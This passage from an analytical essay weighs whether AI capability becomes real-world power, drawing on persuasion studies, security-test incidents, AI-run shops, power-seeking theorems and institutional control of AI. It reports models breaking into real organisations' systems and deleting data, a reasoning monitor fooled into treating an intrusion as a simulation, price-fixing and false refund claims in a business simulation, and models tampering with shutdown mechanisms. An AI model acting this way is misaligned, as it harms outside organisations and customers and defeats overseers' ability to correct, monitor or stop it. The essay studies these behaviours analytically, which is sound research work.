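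Few experiments have put the participants' own money at stake. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues gave people a quiz with a bonus for right answers. Either a person or Anthropic's Claude tried to talk them into a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. Claude succeeded more often than the human persuaders, even though the researchers paid the humans for succeeding. Participants it steered towards wrong answers earned less as a result.

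This is probably the best evidence against the prediction about persuasion, but it's limited. The participants lost a small bonus because they believed something false, and never knowingly chose to harm themselves. The human persuaders had a reason to try hard, but they weren't trained negotiators or professional fraudsters. We don't yet know whether AI is more persuasive than those professionals when someone's savings are at stake.

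The setting also matters, because the researchers in all these experiments recruited the audience and paid them to take part. Outside an experiment, a chatbot with no audience has to find one, and a person who has time to think can ask a friend before sending money. Companies whose assistants talk to millions of people every day already have an audience, and their customers have some reason to trust what the assistants say.

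### Hacking

AI capability has had more direct effects in computer security. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examines four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. In each test, a model had to retrieve secret information from a practice target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models also ran without the security safeguards Anthropic puts on released models, which is normal for such tests.

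Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used information from one of them to get into a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into unrelated organisations' accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real. When Anthropic reran parts of that incident, the model usually carried on instead of stopping. In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after failing to abort its task. In each run, a single copy of a model worked for between 10 and 34 hours.

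Nobody at these organisations had decided to trust Claude. A bank manager has authority because her colleagues know who she is and accept her decisions, but a computer gives anyone who enters her password the same access it gives her. Much of the authority inside computer systems therefore depends only on having the right information, which AI systems are good at finding. The fifteen systems installed Mythos 5's software because it came from a repository that people use every day, so Mythos 5 also benefited from existing trust.

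Models from Google, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during tests in summer 2026. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of the models got in by basic means, including passwords and keys left exposed. Patience and speed seem to have mattered more in these break-ins than new ideas.

These incidents don't fully support the intelligence account, because people gave the models the tools, the computers, many uninterrupted hours and, by mistake, the connection. Anthropic believes that none of the four would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. But isolation doesn't always work. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions that OpenAI had disclosed a case in which several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment. Lack of resources didn't always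 stop the models either. Mythos 5 once needed to pay for something, failed to find any money, and then found a free alternative.

Anthropic found two recurring faults. The models tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to cause harm to finish the task. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything and no goals beyond the assigned exercise, though whether an AI system would ever want power for itself is a separate question. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models.

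Monitoring might have limited the damage. Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour. But another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning persuaded it that everything was a simulation.

The models got into databases and accounts for a matter of hours, and Anthropic later notified the organisations affected. None of the models gained money, allies or a lasting position. Access is a form of power, because a model that can delete a company's records can do real harm. But to get people to do what they otherwise wouldn't, a system would still have to turn that access into threats or income before anyone locked it out.

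On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining hacking software originally designed to test defences with cheap open models, or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. The NCSC stressed that none of the exploited weaknesses were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. AI made the attacks cheaper, faster and more persistent.

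If the power account is right, people with existing goals and criminal networks should use AI to do more of what they already did. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly judges that AI will very probably make attackers faster and more efficient but is unlikely to change their goals fundamentally.

Attackers also face fewer institutional constraints than defenders. In September David Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He began with a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake, that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. An attacker can use a better tool immediately, but a hospital that wants to let an AI system change its network has to get approval, test the change and keep its machines running in the meantime.

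The finding that attackers used nothing new may not hold for long. By 1 December, two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test the UK's AI Security Institute had built, in which the institute had planted no flaws. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet. The criminals in the November findings were using cheap models, which are weak evidence of what the strongest models can do.

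### Running a business

Running a shop is a different test of whether capability turns into influence, because the owner gives the AI system money and permission from the start. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the company and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems in business roles, let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over a chat service, while people from Andon Labs filled the fridge.

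Claude lost money running the vending business. It passed up a customer's offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and for a while told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire Claude for the job.

By the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop had largely stopped losing money. Newer models were running it, but Anthropic had also added better tools for tracking stock and customers, and a second AI to act as chief executive, which didn't help much. One of the most effective changes was making Claude follow a procedure that included checking prices and delivery times before promising anything. Since Anthropic changed the models and the organisation together, we can't tell how much each contributed.

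The newer version was still easy to fool. It was ready to agree to a contract to buy onions in the future at a fixed price until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures trading. *The Wall Street Journal* also tried the system in its newsroom, where it lost hundreds of dollars after journalists used forged company documents to persuade it to give away its goods. In the newsroom, people talked the AI into acting against its interests, which is the reverse of the usual worry about AI persuasion.

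Better judgement would have prevented many of Claude's losses in the shop, though its position may also have contributed. A human shopkeeper might also give in to customers who spent all day inventing stories, but she could call the owner, recognise a colleague's face or go home. Still, she probably wouldn't need to do any of that to refuse to give away a games console. The shop's failures therefore show that the models of 2025 lacked some kinds of intelligence that exams don't measure, not that intelligence is useless without power.

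Andon Labs also runs a simulation that measures the returns to intelligence almost directly, because every model gets the same starting position. In *Vending-Bench 2* (2025), a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished with about $570 and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, with about $5,500. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000, a record at the time. Better models made more money from the same start, but all three fell far short of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimated good play could earn.

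Some of the extra money came from bad behaviour. Andon Labs reported that Opus 4.6 agreed prices with competitors and falsely told customers it had refunded them. Anthropic's later model Claude Fable 5 also justified price-fixing in a business evaluation, after earlier calling it unethical. A simulation can leave out the lawsuits and lost customers that a real shop might face, so the results may overstate what the same conduct would earn in a real market.

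Large companies have run into other obstacles. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of AI news, summarises an October study which found that AI programming agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review the code. The economic models of complementary inputs describe this bottleneck. A company can also take back authority it has given an AI system when the results disappoint. Meta abandoned a plan to rebuild parts of the company around AI agents and cut some teams by 60 per cent, according to a report that the AI Forecast Ledger cites. The report also described AI agents taking "large-scale, disruptive actions".

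### What each system needed

Only the predictions about geopolitics and persuasion were on record in advance, so the last two columns below are a reconstruction of what a fair-minded defender of each account might have said in early 2025.

| | Needed besides capability | Intelligence account would predict | Power account would predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Up-to-date news, and someone to act on the forecast or an account to bet with | AI overtakes the best people and keeps improving | AI stops near the level of the best people, and its owners take the profits |
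| Persuasion | An audience, and often a developer who trains the model to persuade | Better models get people to do costly things | Opinions shift, but costly actions rarely follow |
| Hacking | An internet connection, tools and time | AI breaks in without anyone's permission | Existing attackers do more of what they already did |
| Business | Money, stock, legal permission, people to do physical work, and checks on decisions | Profits rise with better models | Profits depend on the organisation around the model |

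The intelligence account has its strongest support in hacking, where models gained access that nobody meant to give them. Even there, most of the harm reported by November came from people using AI for their own purposes, which fits the power account. In business, better models earned more from the same start in simulation, which supports the intelligence account, but the real shop also needed procedures and people, which supports the power account. The forecasting results fit both accounts' predictions and won't distinguish between them until we see whether AI systems pull ahead. The persuasion experiments have mostly tested opinions, so they provide little evidence about actions that require sacrifice, on which the two accounts disagree.

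AI capability has turned into influence most where a system only had to get past a computer checking a password, and less where it had to deal with a person who could hesitate, ask for proof or say no. But when a company lets software approve its payments or choose its suppliers, an AI system that can deceive or break into that software no longer has to convince the person who used to make the decision.

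## Whether a capable AI system would seek power

A system that could empty a bank's accounts is harmless unless something leads it to try, such as a person's order or a goal that the money would serve. People who direct AI to seize power are a danger even if the systems have no goals of their own. But an order can also lead to harm that nobody asked for, as when Anthropic's models broke into real companies during the 2026 security tests just to finish an exercise. Most arguments about AI motives concern this kind of behaviour, in which a system with an ordinary goal seeks access, money or control because they are useful.

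### Carlsmith's six premises

The standard version of the argument comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. They also understand the world well enough to see how gaining or losing power would affect those plans. Carlsmith calls them APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems.

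Each of his premises assumes that the earlier ones are true. The labels on the right, which are not his, show how the argument relates to the dispute about intelligence and power.

| By 2070 | What the premise concerns |
|---|---|
| 1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems. | Intelligence |
| 2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them. | Deployers' incentives |
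| 3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | The systems' motives, and deployers' incentives |
| 4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways, causing, say, more than $1 trillion of damage between them. | The systems' motives |
| 5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | Intelligence and position |
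| 6. That will be an existential catastrophe. | What we value |

In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance that all six premises would come true at about 5 per cent, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 per cent. He originally gave the first premise a 65 per cent chance, which implies a chance of about 8 per cent for the other five together if the first came true. Now that companies sell systems that plan and act for hours, most of the remaining doubt is about motives, deployment and what happens afterwards.

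A defender of the power account could have written the premises about deployment. Carlsmith thinks people will build planning systems mainly because planning is so useful, whether for selling products or for winning wars. He admits that many tasks, such as translation, may not need it, and that people have often wrongly assumed that a machine must do a job the way humans do. Planning can also come from a combination of simpler systems. For example, one system might propose business plans, another predict their earnings and a third check whether they are legal. Together they would run a company, although none of them has that goal.

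Competition could make deployers less careful. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a contest between the United States and China could become a race to the bottom on safety. In 2024 a US government commission recommended pursuing human-level AI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

Carlsmith focuses on power-seeking because other faults are easier to contain. He imagines an AI system that runs an electricity grid and, in certain storms, wrongly sends power only to town A. People in town B could suffer badly, but engineers would notice and fix the fault. They would have a much harder job if the system also hacked into other computers to plan its deliveries to town A, or resisted removal from the grid. Such a system could work against the people trying to contain it, unlike nuclear contamination,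 which is hard to clean up but doesn't actively resist.

### Why almost any goal could make power useful

But why would a system that only cares about town A want more computers? The usual answer is instrumental convergence, the thesis that some means, such as resources and survival, serve almost any final goal. Stephen Omohundro proposed a version of it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom gave it its standard form in 2012. Carlsmith lists five of Bostrom's convergent goals:

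- staying in existence, because a system that someone has switched off can't pursue anything
- keeping its present goals, because a system that came to want something else would stop working towards them
- improving its own thinking
- developing better technology
- acquiring resources

The thesis doesn't require an AI system to lust for power or have any feelings. A system whose goal is to prove theorems could use money to rent computers, and so could one whose goal is to make paperclips.

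Simple AI agents have already learned to acquire resources. OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, and gave no reward for touching the objects. The hiders still learned to barricade themselves in with the blocks, and then to lock away the ramps before the seekers could use them. This shows how agents can learn to control useful objects while pursuing an unrelated goal. However, nobody was trying to discourage this behavior, as a developer worried about power-seeking would.

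### Counting options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this reasoning into mathematics. Their agent moves through a finite set of states, one step at a time, and each state gives it a reward. They define the power of a state as the average of the best results an agent could get from there, across many different sets of rewards:

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

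Here *s* is the state whose power we are measuring. *R* is a reward function, which gives every state a number and represents one possible goal. 𝒟 describes how likely each reward function is, and 𝔼 averages over them. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about later rewards, and is near 1 for a patient agent. *V*\* is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from *s*, with later rewards discounted. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

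In a simple example, an agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it ends up in outcome A for good. If it goes right, it reaches a junction where it can choose between outcomes B and C, and it stays in the one it chooses. It cares only about where it ends up. Since we don't know what it prefers, we give each outcome a random reward between 0 and 1. A, B and C are equally likely to be its favourite, so it goes right two times in three.

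The formula also favours the right-hand path. At A the agent can expect a reward of 1/2, the average of one random number. At the junction it can expect 2/3, the average of the larger of two. (That value depends on spreading the rewards evenly between 0 and 1, whereas the two-in-three odds hold for any spread that treats the outcomes alike and rules out ties.)

Now suppose that A means being switched off and the path to the right leads to 99 outcomes instead of two. A random agent would choose to be switched off only one time in a hundred. Turner and colleagues proved more general results. When the options on one side include a copy of everything on the other side, apart from the labels, at least as many of the ways to distribute the same rewards among the states favour the larger side as the smaller. In Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while surviving keeps thousands of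 possibilities open. For a patient agent, most reward functions therefore favour survival, including many unrelated to the game's real score.

More power doesn't always make an option more attractive. Turner and colleagues describe a case in which one path can lead to any of three outcomes, while a more direct path can lead to only two of them. By their measure, the first path has more power (3/4 against 2/3). But an agent with randomly chosen goals will prefer one of the two directly reachable outcomes two times in three, and in those cases it does better to take the direct path.

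The theorems assume an agent that always chooses the best possible action, and real AI systems rarely do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the results to many other ways of making decisions. Neither paper proves that a superintelligent system would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, which Turner and colleagues offer only as a conjecture.

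### When options can't be ranked by power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) looks for a result that depends less on how rewards work. His agent has random preferences over final outcomes and chooses whatever gives it the best result on average. He defines its power by the range of probabilities it can bring about, so it gains power when it can make more things likely or unlikely.

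This partly vindicates instrumental convergence. If one position lets an agent do everything another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If a position widens the agent's options in every direction, as more money or computing power roughly does, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will even run some risk for it. Survival fits this pattern, because a surviving agent that wants the result its destruction would bring can usually get it by doing nothing. Free information also fits, because an agent can always ignore it.

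But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney shows that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule one out, leaving the other three equally likely, or make one three times as likely as each of the others. The table compares the two options for agents that value each outcome at either 0 or 1.

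| | Rule out one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Resulting probabilities | 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Value to an agent that dislikes only one outcome | 1 | 5/6 |
| Value to an agent that likes only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

We can't say which option an agent would find more useful unless we know something about its goals. An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome.

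This difficulty disappears when the power in question is absolute or nearly so. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and no agent of the kind he describes could do better than that. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, so he expects instrumental convergence to predict much more about systems with a good chance of getting such power than about systems in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have rivals and seeking power is very risky.

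Under his definition, however, one person can gain power without anyone else losing it. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that each would accept any topping another suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. An agent's search for power threatens other people when they want something different from what the agent wants and won't give way, which is likely if an AI system tries to take over a country.

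### How position changes motive

Tarsney's result means that whether a system would seek power depends partly on its chance of getting it. Suppose a system values controlling everything at 1, failing in the attempt at 0, and carrying on with its present work at 0.9. If it maximises expected value, it gains from an attempt only if the chance of success is above 90 per cent. With a 30 per cent chance, it would not try. If someone then gave it control of its own monitoring and the chance rose to 95 per cent, it would have a reason to try, even though its goals had not changed.

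Carlsmith makes a similar point about people. Hardly anyone sets out to build a billion-dollar company, because the effort is enormous and success is unlikely. But most people would walk across the street to pick up a cheque for that amount. He therefore thinks the modest ambitions of most humans are poor evidence that a much more capable agent would be modest too.

Both accounts can use the idea that a system's motive to seek power depends on its chance of success. Greater intelligence may raise that chance, so the motive could appear late, in a system that had behaved well while it was weaker. The system's position also affects its chance. Good monitoring, rivals who would resist and authority that people can withdraw all make an attempt less worthwhile. These safeguards could discourage a system from trying, and also stop it if it did.

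### Robbing a bank

Someone could accept all of this and still doubt that AI systems would try to disempower humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that writers on the subject run together three claims:

- *Goal realisation:* some things, such as money and power, would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
- *Goal pursuit:* a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
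- *Catastrophic goal pursuit:* they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. So showing that something would help an agent achieve its goals (goal realisation) doesn't establish that the agent would pursue it (goal pursuit). Thorstad does want his salary, but wanting a salary is very different from wanting to rule the world, so goal pursuit doesn't establish the catastrophic version. Carlsmith's argument depends on something close to that version. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises a related objection, that power-seeking scenarios usually involve an agent with one overriding goal, whereas evolved agents such as humans have no single goal that governs everything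 else.

Thorstad also doubts that the theorems help. He imagines replacing the off switch with "Dreamland", a large network of states that a system can never leave and in which it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, Turner and colleagues' mathematics implies that most reward functions favour going there, which would make it an easy safety measure. More plausibly, a sensible agent would see that its states are much the same and treat them as one. In that case, we can learn little from the number of states about whether the agent would accept being switched off. The one-in-a-hundred figure above has the same weakness, because it depends on treating 99 outcomes as equally distinct.

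Thorstad's strongest point is that an agent's values aren't assigned at random. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would describe a person who robs old ladies, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become that person. An AI system's goals aren't random either, because developers train it, usually on a lot of human writing and with some idea of what they want.

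The philosopher Dmitri Gallow argued in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that random desires make certain choices somewhat more likely but guarantee very little about what an agent will do. He found a bias towards preserving one's desires and towards choices that leave more choices later. But disempowering humans might reduce an agent's later choices, since it would leave fewer agents to deal with. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that the possibility of being overridden by a human is a disadvantage to an agent whatever it wants, so the argument doesn't need to assume random desires. The paper leaves open how large the disadvantage is.

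Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that Gallow's negative results also assume random desires. Whether future systems would seek power depends on the goals they will actually have, and training can produce goals that developers didn't intend. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained a system to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters. It learned to pick up shields, which protected it, and kept collecting them where there were no monsters.

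Thorstad answers that examples like this come from very simple systems, and that language models understand human values much better. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose it was superintelligent and aimed only to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for good moral reasons. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it will act, as Claude Fable 5's reversal on price-fixing showed.

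### What defenders can say, and what current models do

The best reply to Thorstad is that the argument doesn't need most intelligent agents to want control of humanity. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only that some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, and his fifth requires that the effects accumulate. Tarsney remarks that a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent system would be more than enough to worry about. Thorstad already has scruples that stop him from robbing banks, but developers have to give an AI system scruples and then check that they hold in situations the training didn't cover.

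Whether developers have managed this is an empirical question. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) concludes that the philosophical criticisms change the evidence defenders must provide but do not remove the concern.

The most direct tests involve shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish gave leading models a task in an environment that contained a mechanism for shutting them down. In results released in 2025 and published in a journal in 2026, some models interfered with the mechanism so that they could complete the task. This is a small-scale example of the behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts.

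The models might also have resisted shutdown because they misunderstood their instructions. In July 2025 Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda argued that the instructions were ambiguous, since the models had to guess whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown came first. When they told the models explicitly that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because Schlatter and his colleagues found that some models interfered even after an explicit instruction not to. Still, the sensitivity to wording suggests that many of these models were trying to do what they thought they had been asked to do, rather than trying to preserve themselves.

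*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) summarises questionnaire results from 2023 in which larger models expressed stronger preferences for keeping their goals, and models with more training on human feedback were more inclined to avoid being shut down. It also describes a 2026 study by Potter and colleagues of cases in which models acted to preserve *another* model. The paper warns that a model's choice to keep running in a test doesn't show that self-preservation is its motive. That caution is right, but a defender of the intelligence account can partly set it aside, because a system that disables its off switch to finish a task is as hard to switch off as one that does so to preserve itself.

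In Thorstad's terms, current models provide some evidence of goal pursuit but no direct evidence of catastrophic goal pursuit. They sometimes seek access or more time because it helps with a task. Training evidently makes a large difference as well. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 break-in, two newer models did severe harm much less often than Mythos 5, which we wouldn't expect if power-seeking followed automatically from capability. But they still did severe harm in many of the runs, which is still a poor record.

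The lack of catastrophic attempts is less reassuring than it looks, because no model so far has had a realistic chance of controlling a country. If Tarsney is right, a system that would seize near-absolute power given the chance might behave well until then. But good behaviour isn't evidence of hidden ambition either, since a system without such ambition would behave the same way. A more informative experiment would keep the model and its task fixed, vary how much the model could gain and how likely it was to get caught, and measure whether it sought more power as its prospects improved. The model would have to believe that the opportunity was real.

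Bales and colleagues note that humans might deliberately train AI systems to seek power. In that case, the argument would no longer depend on instrumental convergence, and the uncertainty about accidental motives would not matter. Developers could do this without intending a coup. A company that rewards an AI agent for taking customers from its rivals, or an army that rewards one for winning simulated wars, is already training it to gain power over others.

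## How institutions grant, withhold and shape power

An army that trains an AI system on simulated wars still has to decide whether to let it fire a real missile. Defenders of the power account think decisions like this matter more than how clever the system is. They have three reasons, concerning consent, ownership and competition. Writers often present these together, but a reader can accept any one and reject the others.

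### Consent, ownership and competition

The consent claim is that power depends on other people's cooperation. Patel argues that Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate, not because of anything his brain could do in isolation. The idea is older than AI. In *Economy and Society* (1922), the sociologist Max Weber described three grounds on which people accept a ruler's authority: custom, devotion to an exceptional leader, and rules about who holds which office. The philosopher Hannah Arendt went further in *On Violence* (1970), arguing that power belongs to a group and lasts only while the group stays together, so even a tyrant needs a secret police that will obey him. She allowed one possible exception, robot soldiers, which might let one man destroy anyone he pleased at the push of a button.

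The ownership claim is that AI's harms depend on who owns and directs it. Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021) traces the mines, warehouses and low-paid labour behind AI systems, and concludes that they mostly serve interests that are already dominant. Meredith Whittaker argued in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) that recent progress in AI relied on data and computing power that only a few technology companies had, which gave those companies influence over research. The AI Now Institute, which Crawford and Whittaker founded, stresses in *Artificial Power* (2025) that many people encounter AI mainly as something an employer or a government uses on them. In *Power and AI* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar adds that good results aren't enough to justify such power, so a company could use its AI only for good and still have no right to decide for everyone else.

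The competition claim is that rivalry can cause harm that nobody chose. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe objected to dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse, because both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. Suppose AI makes it easier to find nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers. A country that fears losing its weapons might then feel pressure to strike first, even if every AI system works as designed and nobody wants a war.

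A small example shows how this can happen in business. Two companies each have a new AI product, which they can test for three months or release now. If only one releases now, it takes the whole market, worth 10. If both make the same choice, they get 5 each. Every product released untested also costs each company 3 in accidents and lost public trust. The table gives one company's result.

| | Rival tests | Rival releases now |
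|---|---|---|
| **Test** | 5 | −3 |
| **Release now** | 7 | −1 |

Releasing now is better by 2 whatever the rival does, so both companies release and end up with −1, although both could have had 5 by testing. Cleverer managers would face the same table, though they might be better at reaching a deal. A fine of more than 2 for releasing an untested product would make testing the better choice in both columns.

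One of these claims can hold where another fails. If Arendt was right about robot soldiers, whoever owned them would have great power without anyone's consent. Someone could also accept the consent claim but doubt that ownership gives much control, because engineers can strike, customers can leave and parliaments can change the law. The competition claim applies even to two small firms with decent owners and no authority over anybody. It can also conflict with the ownership claim, because a monopolist has no rival to race against, and breaking up the monopoly might start a race.

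The claims are also compatible with the intelligence account. Carlsmith uses competition among deployers to explain why people would release AI systems that might seek power.

### Where to break the chain

We can write Narayanan and Kapoor's causal chain, from capability to power to loss of control, as a product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{loss of control}) = P(\text{power}) \times P(\text{loss of control} \mid \text{power})$$

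The overall risk is the chance that AI systems gain enough power to pose a catastrophic risk, multiplied by the chance of losing control if they do. If both chances are 0.5, the overall risk is 0.25. Cutting either one to 0.05 reduces the overall risk to 0.025, so the choice between them depends on which one people can actually reduce.

Narayanan and Kapoor concentrate on the link from capability to power because they think ordinary engineering can do much to keep one from leading to the other. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay borrows several methods from other fields. Security engineers give each program only the access it needs for its task. After the 2010 Flash Crash, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too sharply. Designers can also make an AI system's actions reversible, or have the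 system pass a decision to a person when it is uncertain.

They don't want a person to approve every action. They argue that in most cases the person would end up approving actions without really checking them, or the company would lose to a less careful rival. They expect businesses to want good controls anyway, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. They also predict that more and more jobs will consist of supervising AI and specifying what it should do.

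This plan looks much more promising if AI systems never become far more capable than people with AI to help them, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project disagree. In 2025 they predicted that within two to ten years, AI systems would start improving themselves until they could do things such plans assume are impossible. If a system can get round any restriction, people's safety depends on its goals, so Alexander and his colleagues don't think control is enough without alignment.

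The two places to intervene are less separate than they look in the formula. A system that doesn't seek power is less likely to acquire it, so alignment also weakens the link between capability and power. Restrictions also help if a system's goals are bad, because a system that runs one power station can do less damage than one that runs the whole grid. The 2026 break-ins during Anthropic's security tests illustrate both points. Either proper isolation or a model that stopped when it encountered evidence that its targets were real would probably have prevented them.

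### Cautious hospitals and hasty armies

The plan works only if institutions keep using these controls even when dropping them would save money or time. Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions will be careful where mistakes could seriously hurt people. In an earlier paper they listed about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime or which children are at risk of abuse. Most still relied on simple, decades-old methods.

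Past failures give institutions good reason to be cautious. The software company Epic sold hospitals a complex tool that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Its predictions relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor had spotted the problem.

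Narayanan and Kapoor also expect slow adoption where safety isn't an issue. Factories took about 40 years to benefit much from electricity, because owners had to redesign whole buildings and reorganise the work. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project reply that this evidence comes from the most cautious adopters, whereas the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Doctors started asking ChatGPT for advice without waiting for a hospital board to approve it, even if hospitals never bought a good sepsis tool. One study they cite found that 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. In a survey of government employees, 51 per cent said they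 used AI daily or several times a week. Alexander and his colleagues argue that AI spreads faster than older software because people can consult it much as a lawyer consults a paralegal.

These figures, all from 2025 or earlier, measure use rather than authority. A doctor who asks a chatbot whether she has missed anything still signs the prescription. But if she nearly always takes its advice, the chatbot influences her patients' treatment even though no institution decided to let it.

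Whether hasty adopters force everyone else to move as fast depends on what happens to those who wait. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Waymo, which reportedly had a strong safety culture, did better than its rivals in self-driving cars. Cruise moved faster, had worse safety results and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But Cruise fell behind partly because a regulator could take away its licence, and no regulator has that power over an army.

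Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, but Alexander and his colleagues consider the military one of the three most important adopters, along with the government and the AI companies. So the two sides have largely been arguing about different institutions.

The US government adopted AI quickly. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts that defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The company went through 18 months of vetting to get a top-secret clearance, so the government was careful in some respects. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and a month later Anthropic and the government announced a deal to offer Claude to all three branches of government. By February 2026, the Treasury, the State Department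 and the Department of Health and Human Services were among the agencies with access to Claude or other Anthropic products.

Fox News reported that the military has also confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict with Iran, while saying that humans made the final decisions. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that people will stay in charge, but not their expectation that AI will spread slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous. It's hard to know how much control a final human decision provides if an officer has only minutes to check the software's recommendations.

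### Anthropic against the Pentagon

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on how the military could use Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to wage war autonomously and that existing law didn't account for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

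On 24 February 2026, according to the California court, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers who might help an adversary sabotage military systems. Or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

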